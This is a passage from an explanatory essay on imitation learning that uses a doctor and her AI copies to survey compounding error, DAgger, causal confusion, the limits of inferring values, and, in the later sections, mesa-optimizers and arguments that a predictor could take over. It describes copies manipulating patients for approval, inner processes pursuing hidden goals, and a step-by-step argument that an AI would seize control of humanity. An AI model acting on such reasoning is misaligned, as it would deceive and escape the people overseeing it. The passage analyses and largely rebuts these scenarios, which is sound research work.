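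This problem appeared in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated how to steer around a floating track, and a simple program learned to copy the steering. More laps of demonstration did not make the program fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed almost nothing about how to recover from a bad position. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The program trained to copy it often got stuck against obstacles, because the demonstrations included no jumps from that position.

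The Mario copy had learned a habit without its purpose. Anyone who wanted to reach the end of the stage would have tried jumping. But the copy was only four linear classifiers, one for each button, so its failure is weak evidence of what a large neural network would learn from the same records.

### Asking the demonstrator what to do

The doctor can fix this by giving advice on the copy's charts, but not by supplying more of her own records. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into a method called DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation". Engineers first train a copy on her records. They let it work and ask her what she would have done at each point it reached. They add her answers to the data, train a new copy on everything collected so far, and repeat. After many rounds, they keep the copy that does best on a validation test.

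In the early rounds, the demonstrator can make some of the decisions herself. Otherwise the first, clumsy copies may fill the data with situations that later copies never enter.

If each round has enough practice runs and the number of rounds is roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the copies has an extra cost of about $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy available to the learner could have achieved on the situations from all the rounds. If the learner is too simple to represent the doctor's judgment, $\epsilon_N$ stays high no matter how often the engineers ask her.

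DAgger worked well in both games. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off the track. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In Mario, the best version traveled about 3,030 units per stage, on stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The gain was smaller in a handwriting test, where accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. In that test, a wrong guess could affect only how the program read the next letter.

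The method needs a demonstrator who knows what to do. The planner in Mario had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact consequences of every action, so it had a good answer even in positions it would never have reached. The doctor could only guess what to do with ten thousand copies of herself, so the method would guarantee only that the copy does about as well as someone acting on her guesses.

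DAgger also requires the copy to enter the relevant situations during training. To collect the doctor's advice on running ten thousand copies, engineers would have to let the copy run them or build a realistic enough simulation.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

An average error rate doesn't show how the errors are spread. A 1 percent error rate over runs of 100 steps could come from one mistake in every run, which puts every run at risk. It could also come from one run in a hundred that is wrong from start to finish, while the rest are perfect. A copy that makes one mistake in every run is easy to rule out, because every demonstration contains evidence against it.

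Foster and colleagues use this fact to remove the dependence on $T$. They count the runs in which the copy departs from the demonstrator at any point, rather than averaging over single decisions. For behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the shortfall in expected total reward is at most

$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $R$ is the largest total reward possible in one run, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $n$ is the number of demonstrated runs. The formula does not include the length of a run, so with $R = 1$, a million candidate policies, a thousand demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the copy loses at most about 0.14 whether the runs last 50 steps or 500. If every step can give a reward, $R$ grows with the length of the run, $T$, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ rather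 than $T^2$.

The theorem assumes that the learner's set of policies contains the demonstrator's policy exactly and doesn't grow much as runs get longer. The second assumption is usually reasonable when the same parameters make every decision, as in a language model. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic. The doctor who orders a blood test in four out of five identical cases is not, and for demonstrators like her the loss is only guaranteed to shrink with the square root of the number of demonstrations. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can again grow with the square of the run's length. Foster and colleagues prove that even asking the demonstrator for advice during training cannot avoid this in the worst case.

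No network can reproduce the doctor exactly, and the effect of a slight mismatch depends on how it is measured. If the closest available policy is off by a small amount per decision, the length of the run can again multiply that error. If the policy is close to her over whole runs, by a stricter measure of distance, the error still doesn't depend on length. Nobody has shown which case applies to a large network trained on human records.

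Their experiments support the theorem under favorable conditions. They trained copies on a simulated walking figure and on the Atari game BeamRider, with runs of 50 to 500 steps and rewards rescaled to keep the totals comparable. Longer runs did not lead to noticeably larger losses, and in BeamRider the copies did slightly better. But the demonstrators were neural networks, and each copy had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so an exact match was possible. In a third task, a small language model learned to close brackets in the right order. Its losses rose with length, apparently because longer strings require a more complicated policy.

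In one of their constructed examples, two possible demonstrators are hard to distinguish using records of their behavior. One situation would immediately reveal which demonstrator is at work, but neither ever visits it. A learner that deliberately goes there needs only a few runs to identify the demonstrator. DAgger doesn't help, because nothing leads its copies there. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it suggests that a well-chosen question about a strange case could teach engineers more about the doctor than another year of her records.

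### Steering angles and doses

The results so far suit choices from a list, such as the next word of a text or a yes-or-no decision about an antibiotic. But a copy will almost never exactly match a steering angle or a dose in milligrams. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a learner can bring its average error down to about $1/n$ and still have no chance of an exact match. The theorem of Foster and colleagues isn't useful here because it counts any departure as a failure.

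The errors can also grow much faster. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the copy's error when it acts for $T$ steps is at least a constant times $1.05^T$ times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the copy's policy is. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200 steps.

In these problems, a disturbance dies out quickly if nobody touches the controls or if the expert is in charge. But the learner doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its actions. For example, two vehicles might each be steady when left alone, and each have its own expert driver, whose way of steering would make the other vehicle swerve more and more. The learner can't tell from the records which vehicle it has. Leaving the wheel alone would be safe in both, but the experts don't do that. Any simple policy that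 imitates them well enough on the records will make one of the vehicles unstable.

In a simulation of such a system, even random inputs eventually did better than every policy that had learned from the expert. The random inputs caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up.

The proof covers simple imitators, whose actions vary smoothly with the current situation, don't depend on earlier ones, and contain at most a fixed kind of random noise. If the system is unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from the expert's records can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case, however complicated its policy. But plain behavior cloning avoids the problem if the expert's runs cover a wide enough range of states around the usual path. Both results concern the worst case, and many real tasks are surely easier.

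*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical basis for two remedies that robotics engineers already use. In one of them, action chunking, the robot looks at its situation, predicts several actions, and carries them out before it looks again. In a system that settles down by itself, the robot's constant reactions may keep an error growing, and a short stretch without reactions lets the error die out. With long enough chunks, the total squared error in action is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, and the constant doesn't depend on the length of the task. The robot has to carry out the whole chunk, because predicting several actions and using only the first does not help.

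One experiment tested this on a difficult simulated robot task called tool_hang, with policies trained on 100 expert runs. It varied how many of the predicted actions the robot carried out before looking again, from one to all of them. Carrying out slightly more than one greatly raised the success rate. How far ahead the policy predicted mattered much less.

Chunking fails when a system doesn't settle down by itself, and then the engineers have to change the data. They can slightly disturb the expert's actions during some demonstrations while recording the actions the expert intended. The records then show how the expert gets back on course. They must leave the other demonstrations undisturbed, because the disturbances shift the path, and a copy trained only on disturbed runs would learn the shifted path. Unlike DAgger, this method takes only one round of data collection. Zhang and colleagues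 found that with enough disturbance it did about as well as more elaborate methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger.

For the doctor's copy, this kind of noise would be like making small changes to some of her doses under safe conditions and recording how she responds. It would teach the copy a good deal about correcting ordinary mistakes. But small disturbances only produce situations close to her usual work, and running ten thousand copies is very far from that work.

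### An imitator that asks for help

Most of these methods assume that training can restart after a mistake, as when a kart that falls off the track is put back in the middle. A patient's lost trust in a doctor can't be reset this way. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues, which queries the demonstrator with whatever probability it hasn't assigned to its own actions, needs neither restarts nor a limit on how bad an outcome can be.

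The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight, a number for how believable the model is before any evidence. As the demonstrator acts, models that predicted her choices well gain weight. The imitator ranks the models by weight, and a model qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. For each action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any qualifying model gives.

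Suppose three models of the doctor are still serious candidates when a patient with a cold asks for an antibiotic. They assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to her declining, and so 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to her prescribing. The copy takes each action with the lowest probability any of the models assigns to it, so it declines with probability 0.6, prescribes with probability 0.1, and asks the doctor with the remaining 0.3. If all three models assigned the same probabilities, it would never ask.

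With probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight, the true model of the demonstrator always stays among the serious models. The probability of asking shrinks toward zero over time, although the questions may never stop. As long as the true model stays among the serious ones, the method's limit on events unlikely under the demonstrator holds. Nobody has to specify in advance which events are bad.

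Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of her. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per simulation. That was about 4 percent of the clients' requests, since on most steps no client wanted anything. Clients would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, and none left.

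The formal guarantee is much weaker than that performance. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about $2 \times 10^{50}$. That sum can't exceed the number of steps, so the theorem adds nothing in this example. The limit on bad events is similarly loose. It tightens only with a power of the logarithm of how rare the event is when the demonstrator acts, so it is useful only for events that are extraordinarily unlikely when she does.

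The method also has practical drawbacks. Engineers should set $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, but they don't know that weight. The doctor has to stay on call indefinitely. The most serious drawback is that the list must contain a model that matches her exactly, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings.

That last requirement matters most in a situation no person has faced. Ideally, the models' predictions of what the doctor would do with ten thousand copies would differ, and the imitator would ask her. But models that learned from the same records could all make the same wrong prediction, and the imitator might then act confidently without asking.

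### Losing the way and wanting something else

Drift alone is no evidence that a system has acquired motives that the people it imitates don't have. A system trained to imitate drivers can steer a kart off the track without wanting to, and a system trained to imitate doctors can likewise make one dosing error after another.

The theorems also hold if the copy lacks the doctor's motives or doesn't care about anything. Ross and Bagnell's bound applies to every way of assigning costs between 0 and 1, including the costs the doctor herself would assign. A copy that rarely errs and recovers quickly would therefore serve her values almost as well as she does, even if nobody can say what those values are. This is encouraging for someone who needs only the same choices in the same kind of work.

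The bounds apply only to that kind of work, however, because they compare the doctor and the copy in the same environment, and engineers measure the error rate on runs from that environment. An error rate of 1 percent on the ward does not limit the error rate after the copy gains the power to replicate. Cohen and colleagues allow the environment to change over time, but they then compare the copy with a doctor who has the same power, and nobody has observed how she would use it.

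Motives may still affect how well a copy recovers. A copy that had acquired the doctor's concern for her patients might notice that a patient was getting worse and look for the reason, even if the chart resembled nothing in the records. A copy that had only matched her habits, or had learned the wrong cause of her decisions, would be more likely to stay stuck, as Mario did against the obstacle. Engineers could test this by disturbing the copy's work and observing what it tries to restore. A good recovery would be some evidence that the copy had learned a goal, though not necessarily the doctor's, since a copy whose only goal was to keep its appointment book full would recover from many of the same disturbances.

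## Why recorded behavior does not settle what people value

Even if the doctor's copy made no mistakes on her charts, so that the $T^2\epsilon$ bound was zero, the copy could still have learned the wrong values, because more than one set of values would have produced the same charts.

### Welfare and approval

The doctor may care about her patients' welfare, or she may care about their approval. Her refusal to prescribe an antibiotic the patient wanted looks like evidence against the second explanation. But "approval" could mean what patients think of her a year later, and patients tend to come to approve of a doctor who was honest with them. So in every recorded case, the treatment that was best for the patient could also have earned the most lasting approval.

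An engineer who starts out 60 percent confident in welfare ($W$) and 40 percent in approval ($A$) can update on the records $D$ with Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(A \mid D)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(A)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(a_i \mid s_i, W)}{P(a_i \mid s_i, A)}$$

If both accounts give the blood test a probability of 0.8, that entry leaves the odds between them unchanged. The same is true of every other entry, so after a million of them the odds are still 60 to 40.

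The two accounts predict different behavior when the system can win approval without giving better care. With ten thousand copies, it could phone every patient each week and talk them into gratitude for whatever care they got. Suppose a doctor who cared about welfare would do this with probability 0.02, and one who cared about approval with probability 0.9. A copy that weighted the two accounts by their odds, 60 to 40, would make the calls with probability $0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.9 \approx 0.37$. The cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues, if it had both accounts on its list, would take each option with the lower of its two probabilities. It would make the calls 2 percent of the time, decline to make them 10 percent of the time, and ask the doctor the other 88 percent. If the engineer saw the doctor herself refuse to make the calls just once, the odds would move to 58.8 to 4, or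 about 94 percent for welfare.

Real records can help distinguish concern for patients' welfare from a wish for their approval, because doctors sometimes treat unconscious patients who have no relatives and will never know who looked after them. If careful treatment of such a patient has a probability of 0.9 under the welfare account and 0.5 under the approval account, ten careful treatments multiply the odds in favor of the welfare account by $1.8^{10}$, or about 357. That would nearly rule out a wish for patients' approval, but a wish for colleagues' approval would need a different test. Some other rival accounts may predict different behavior from the welfare account only in situations that no doctor has been in.

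### Recovering rewards from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out from someone's behavior what reward they are pursuing, where a reward is a number for how good each situation or action is. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards for which a given way of behaving would be optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition. Call the demonstrator's choice in each situation $a_1$, let the matrix $P_a$ hold the chances that action $a$ leads from each situation to each other one, and let $\gamma$ be a discount on later rewards. A list of rewards $R$, one for each situation, fits the behavior if for every other action $a$

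$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each situation, which is the total discounted reward if the demonstrator carries on as usual. The condition therefore requires that her usual action lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Setting every reward to zero always satisfies this condition, because a person who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently.

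The answer is less empty if people choose noisily, taking better actions more often but not always. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem for this case. If we know the discount and what each action leads to, the choice probabilities fix the reward up to a term that depends only on the situation. Any function $\Phi$ of the situation $s$ turns one fitting reward into another, where $s'$ is the situation that follows:

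$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

This is harmless as long as actions keep having the same effects. But *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that one of the rewards that fit the behavior is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes the action. This reward favors whatever the doctor usually did. The same equations imply that an agent with this reward would repeat her old choices with the same probabilities, whatever those choices led to. If an infection became resistant to a standard drug, a doctor who cared about her patients would switch drugs once she knew, but this agent would keep prescribing the old one even though it also knew about the resistance.

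Observing people in varied environments makes it easier to infer what they value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the effects of actions differ enough between environments, a reward learned from all of them will carry over to new ones, even if it isn't exactly the true reward. This is encouraging for language models, because human text covers a huge variety of environments. But such results assume that people choose well or make only random mistakes.

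### Values and mistakes

People also make systematic mistakes. A doctor who converts a patient's weight from pounds to kilograms by halving it sets her doses about ten percent too high. She may want the standard dose and be bad at conversion, or want a slightly higher dose and have found a quick way to get it. Anyone who knows her would choose the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what justifies that choice.

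We can model a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all her skill and biases. Any reward is compatible with any behavior, because we can choose a planner that produces that behavior whatever the reward is.

We cannot single out the sensible description by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, which is the usual response to this kind of result. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Given the sensible description of the doctor, a few more lines of code can run her planner on her reward to get her behavior, then build a silly description from it. In one silly description, she wants nothing and acts this way regardless. In another, she wants only to perform, at each moment, whatever action she performs. So a silly description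 is never much longer than the sensible one, and may be much shorter.

A worse case comes from reversing both the goal and the planning. A doctor who wants her patients well and plans fairly competently can also be described as a doctor who wants them ill and is almost perfectly bad at making them ill. The two descriptions predict the same behavior everywhere and are nearly the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible description is longer than the silly ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is, for instance why irrelevant numbers sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. Which description is shortest also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible description is a single character. And neural networks don't search for the shortest program, so they may have other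 tendencies that favor the sensible description.

The theorem is less damaging to imitation than it sounds, because it assumes an observer who already knows what the doctor would do in every situation. A copy with that knowledge could act as she would without any view about her values. Not knowing her values becomes a problem when engineers try to improve on her by keeping the values they think they have found and replacing the planner with a better one. On the sensible reading, the doses become correct. On the reading in which she wants slightly higher doses, nothing changes, and on the reversed reading the copy starts to harm patients efficiently. It is also a problem when a copy has to go beyond its records, because the copy then needs some account of why she did what she did.

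Every day, people infer what others want from how they behave, and they often agree about the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they make, which they could not have learned from behavior and a preference for simple explanations alone. A model trained to imitate people therefore needs those assumptions too, and whether it can learn them from human writing is a separate question.

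### The brake light

An imitator can even treat an effect of an action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) popularized the example of a network that learns to drive from a camera showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking very well from the light, but when it drives the car itself, it fails to brake because the light stays off until it brakes.

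They tested this by adding a little information to five simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they printed a number on the screen showing the player's previous action. The imitator that could see the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the one that couldn't, but it played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which added no artificial information. It compared a network that saw the car's recent path with one that did not.

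| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the better predictions had almost twice as many collisions. A lower loss on the doctor's charts could be misleading in the same way. If she types "advised rest and fluids" after deciding against an antibiotic, a copy trained on finished charts may learn to decline the antibiotic when that note is there, but a new chart won't have the note yet when the copy has to decide.

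To repair the copies, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then looked for the subset that reflected the true causes. For Pong they described the screen by 30 numbers, which gives about a billion subsets, so they had the network play with only some of them and estimated how much each input helped. On Pong and one other Atari game, this recovered all the performance lost by adding the extra number. But the search used the score, which the demonstrations didn't contain. They also asked the expert what to do in the situations where the network's action depended most on which subset it used. That helped on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games.

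Later remedies also rely on something besides the demonstrations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the knowledge that the previous action is the likely source of the problem, so it needs no practice in the environment. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use control over how each run starts. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people were looking. Pretraining on large amounts of human data hasn't removed the need for such remedies, at least in robotics, where *PerturBot* (2026) proposes a training method to keep models that combine vision, language and action from relying on shortcuts.

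These experiments are about what triggers an action, not what it is for. But approval usually follows good care, much as the light follows braking, so a copy can mistake approval for the purpose of the care. Most of the networks were small and most of the distractions were deliberate, so I would not expect the same failures from a large language model. The parallel shows only that good predictions don't rule them out.

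### What text adds

Human writing includes people's reasons for acting, which a video of someone driving does not. A doctor may note that she did not prescribe an antibiotic because of drug resistance. Codes of medical ethics, malpractice rulings and novels about charming frauds all describe the difference between helping a patient and winning his approval, and philosophers have invented cases to separate the two. People also often write about whether someone acted intentionally, and this writing conveys the kind of shared assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behavior.

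In principle, the theorem also applies to what people write about their values, because writing is behavior too. A doctor who wanted approval would also write that she cared about her patients' welfare. Such writing helps in practice if a model trained on it tends to interpret a case as people would.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested a small version of this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and had people rate each from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities. People also judged how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers collected similarity scores for the same pairs from various language models, and gave each model's scores to a simple learning program as its only information about how the actions were related.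 The program tried 25 of the actions over 1,000 steps and received human ratings as rewards. It then had to choose among the other 25 without further learning.

Programs that used more human-like similarity scores chose better among the new actions. The rank correlation between human-likeness and average rating, where 1 would be a perfect match in order, was 0.63 for morality, 0.53 for compassion, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. The correlation was negative for how difficult an action was. In a control test, a program with human similarity scores took about 38 immoral actions while learning, compared with about 594 for one that judged similarity by the length of the description.

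Wynn and colleagues say that human-like representations help but are not sufficient. The program learned from ratings rather than by imitation. All the actions came from one category of an ethics dataset, and the raters were English speakers in the United States. The new actions were the same kind as the old ones, and people had no trouble rating them. So the result supports the claim that human-like concepts help a learner extend a value from familiar cases to similar ones.

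That may be enough for the weekly phone calls. People have a lot of experience with flattery and propaganda, and a model with roughly human concepts would probably class the calls with those rather than with good bedside manner. It's less clear what the model should do when a patient tells one copy of the doctor a secret and another copy is treating his wife, because the written rules assume that everyone can tell how many doctors there are. If the copies are all one doctor, she already knows the secret, but if they are ten thousand doctors, sharing it is a breach of confidence.

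### Questions without settled answers

The doctor may have no answer to this either. In that case, no records could show her view, because she has none, and even a perfect copy of her would have no answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that people's judgments about values and rationality are unsettled even in ordinary cases. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also change what people say about their own values. The doctor might say that the copies are one person if she is first asked who should be paid, or that they are many if she is first asked who should be blamed, and either answer would be authentic.

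Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, calls such difficulties human safety problems. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), he argued that people, like AI systems, may go wrong outside the conditions that shaped them, and that new powers or very persuasive arguments could corrupt their values. A flawless copy of a decent person is therefore only as safe as that person would be in the same circumstances.

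Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018) gives a reason to expect trouble in extreme cases in particular. It compares moral theories to train lines that share a track for part of the route and then split. In ordinary situations, making people happy, giving them what they want and respecting their choices mostly recommend the same things, so nobody has to decide which of them "good" means. A technology that could make people perfectly happy against their wishes would force people to decide. Welfare and approval are a smaller example, except that here the doctor herself may never have chosen between the two.

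A value can also stop applying altogether. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goal is about things in its model of the world, and who then adopts a better model that doesn't contain them. He proposed a way to translate the goal for simple models. The doctor's rule against telling her patients' secrets to other doctors has this problem, because "other doctors" no longer refers to anything definite. Carlsmith raises a similar worry in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. If an AI learned its concept of lying in terms of one picture of physics, the concept might no longer apply once the AI thinks in terms of another.

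People have ways of dealing with situations no one has faced before. They put off decisions, consult each other, and try things on a small scale first. A model that learned these habits by imitating people would be better prepared than one that learned only their opinions. But these habits are slow, and such models might have to make thousands of decisions before anyone had finished thinking the situation through.

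### How exact the copy must be

If the doctor's records don't determine her values, and her values don't determine what to do in every case, the copy will almost certainly depart in some cases from what she would endorse. Some pessimists think value is so fragile that the best possible world by slightly wrong values may be worthless by the right ones. If so, even a slight difference would be disastrous in a powerful enough system.

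In a toy model, $x$ hours of care produce $10\sqrt{x}$ points each of welfare and approval, while an hour of persuasion produces 0.1 points of approval and no welfare. An extra hour of care adds $5/\sqrt{x}$ points of each, which is more than 0.1 until care reaches 2,500 hours. A doctor who works 2,000 hours a year should therefore spend all of them on care, whether she wants welfare or approval. Ten thousand copies together have 20 million hours. If they want approval, they should spend only 2,500 hours in total on care and the rest on persuasion, which produces 500 points of welfare instead of the roughly 44,700 from spending every hour on care.

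The patients in this model still do slightly better than they did with one doctor. The result would be a disaster only if the persuasion harmed them or used up something they need. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimization for long-term outcomes would end in disaster if the values weren't exactly right, though he thinks nobody has worked out the argument rigorously. He notes that the argument seems to apply equally to any two people, since their values also differ slightly. Yudkowsky thinks current methods will miss human values by much more than a slight difference.

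Carlsmith's main reply is that an AI with the wrong favorite outcome can still be safe if it reliably refuses to go rogue. To show that refusals tolerate some error, he imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. If the AI uses the concept only to reject dishonest actions, the mismatch matters only when the AI meets one of those cases and then does something dangerous. He compares this to an image-recognition network with a slightly odd concept of a cat, which can still sort new photographs reliably even if the picture it would score as most cat-like would look strange to us. Honest people also disagree about some far-fetched cases, and we don't usually conclude that one of them can't be trusted.

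This seems right about the toy model. A copy that wanted approval but refused to manipulate patients would spend its 20 million hours on care, even if its idea of manipulation were somewhat off. But the reply depends on the refusals holding up against whatever else the system wants, and Carlsmith lists several ways they might not. A system that pursues a goal hard may find a route its rules don't quite cover, such as paying somebody else to make the calls. The rules may carry too little weight when the stakes are high, and if they carry unlimited weight, the system may be too afraid of breaking them to be useful. A commenter on his essay doubts that current training would make refusals a deep part of the system, and expects something more like a surface layer over a drive toward results.

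Conscientious doctors turn down requests every week, so a system that learns by imitating them has examples of refusal. They also bend rules when enough is at stake, and a faithful imitator would learn to do the same. But the charts don't show how much would have to be at stake for a given doctor to bend a rule.

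## Whether a predictor could contain a process with its own goals

So far, the copy has erred by drifting away from the doctor's habits or by learning the wrong account of what she values. But training might also build a process inside the copy that pursues an unrelated goal and writes what she would have written only because doing so serves that goal for now. Such a copy could match her charts perfectly and then use its power to replicate for something she never wanted. Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments for a takeover, most of which involve such a process.

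### Why prediction might require planning

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A trained network that runs such a search is an inner optimizer, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer". Its goal is the objective used in its search, which may differ from the loss that engineers used to train it.

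Behavior alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. Two copies of the doctor could write the same dose on the chart but arrive at it differently. One might look it up in something like a memorized table, while the other might predict how the patient would respond to each possible dose and choose the best.

Training is more likely to produce the second copy when cases vary a lot. Hubinger and colleagues make the point with a toy model. A task comes in $N$ kinds of case, each of which needs different behavior. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Building a search routine that contributes $x$ bits to every case costs $f(x)$ bits, and training spreads the rest evenly over the $N$ kinds of case as special tuning. Each case then gets

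$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$. With 10 kinds of case, the total is highest when search contributes 5 bits per case and tuning contributes 997.5. With 100 kinds, the best split is 50 bits from search and 75 from tuning, and with 200 kinds, all the bits come from search. Human writing contains far more than 200 kinds of case.

Search can also be a compact way to store complicated behavior. A general method for finding a path through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. Since training tends to favor simple solutions, it might produce the general method even if it used only one maze.

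Imitating people is another reason a predictor might develop its own goals. People plan, so a system that predicts them has to reason about planning, and it could use the same ability to pursue goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behavior might require something like human judgment, "complete with internal motives". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also finds it plausible that pretraining on what people produce leads to imitating their drives. For the copy of the doctor, this would be the hopeful outcome, because the copy would have her drives.

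But search takes computation every time the system runs, while memorized habits take very little. In 2019, engineers spent far more computation on training most models than on running them, which favored habits. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to become easier for systems that can save intermediate results and reuse them. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering can do this.

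None of this settles what an inner search would be for. If the copy plans a patient's treatment to predict what the doctor would plan, the doctor's goal is one of the facts it reasons about. Each of the six arguments depends on some way for the copy to go from reasoning about a goal to being steered by one.

### The process that decides what to think about

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the target is the idea of an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions and supposedly needs no goals. Yudkowsky replies that it needs goals in order to decide how to think, because it has to choose which information to acquire and which problem-solving strategies to use. Cohen and Hutter adapt this to imitators:

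1. Imitating a person means predicting what she would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are best served by first taking control of humanity and its resources.
5. The process that directs attention will realize this and do it.

They object that taking control of humanity is mainly useful for long-term goals, while a prediction is over almost at once. But most of their reply is about what the process would believe about the effects of its choices.

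Suppose part of the copy of the doctor decides whether to check a patient's allergies or his kidney function first. It might have a simple model, in which its choice affects only the rest of the calculation and so the accuracy of the predicted dose. It might instead have a larger model, in which the choice also changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, with effects on the power supply, the engineers and the rest of the world. During training, the process observes no effects of its choices beyond the calculation. Both models explain its experience equally well, so it has no reason to adopt the larger one.

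The larger model would add complexity even if the copy already had to know a great deal about Earth, including the computer it runs on, to predict a doctor. Cohen and Hutter point out that choosing between actions requires predicting what would follow from the ones not taken. A perfect description of the actual world contains only the action the process took. To evaluate the others, the process needs an additional rule for how a hypothetical choice would change the computer, and that rule makes the model more complicated.

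Computation has small physical side effects, so an unusual calculation might in principle disturb the hardware in a way that affects the outside world. But before this had happened once, the process would have no evidence that it was possible and no reason to try it.

This answer is convincing for a copy trained on finished charts. It would be less convincing if engineers kept training the copy on charts from its own practice, because those charts would contain evidence of what its doses did to patients. Even then, the process would have little use for the larger model as long as each prediction was scored immediately. The danger would come from scoring predictions by how events turned out. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that an oracle that accounts for its own influence may have an incentive to make the world more predictable, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones where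 everybody is dead.

Yudkowsky was also criticizing a different machine, an oracle that improves its own source code and plans how to acquire knowledge. That oracle would see many effects of its choices, so the rebuttal, though right about imitators, doesn't apply to it.

### The demon in the data

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a much stranger possibility in a 2016 blog post. It concerns an idealized predictor that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of its data. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight, and programs that fail to reproduce the data drop out. This way of assigning weights is called the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior. The argument, which Cohen and Hutter name after the demon that Descartes imagined deceiving him, goes roughly like this:

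1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
2. The beings work out that predictors of this kind exist elsewhere, and that people use them to make important decisions.
3. They arrange for some easily readable part of their own universe to spell out data that such a predictor might be trying to explain, such as the doctor's charts.
4. If they happen to choose the right data, the program that contains them explains the charts perfectly, so the predictor takes it seriously.
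5. At a critical moment, the beings change the sequence. The predictor repeats the change as its prediction of what the doctor would do.
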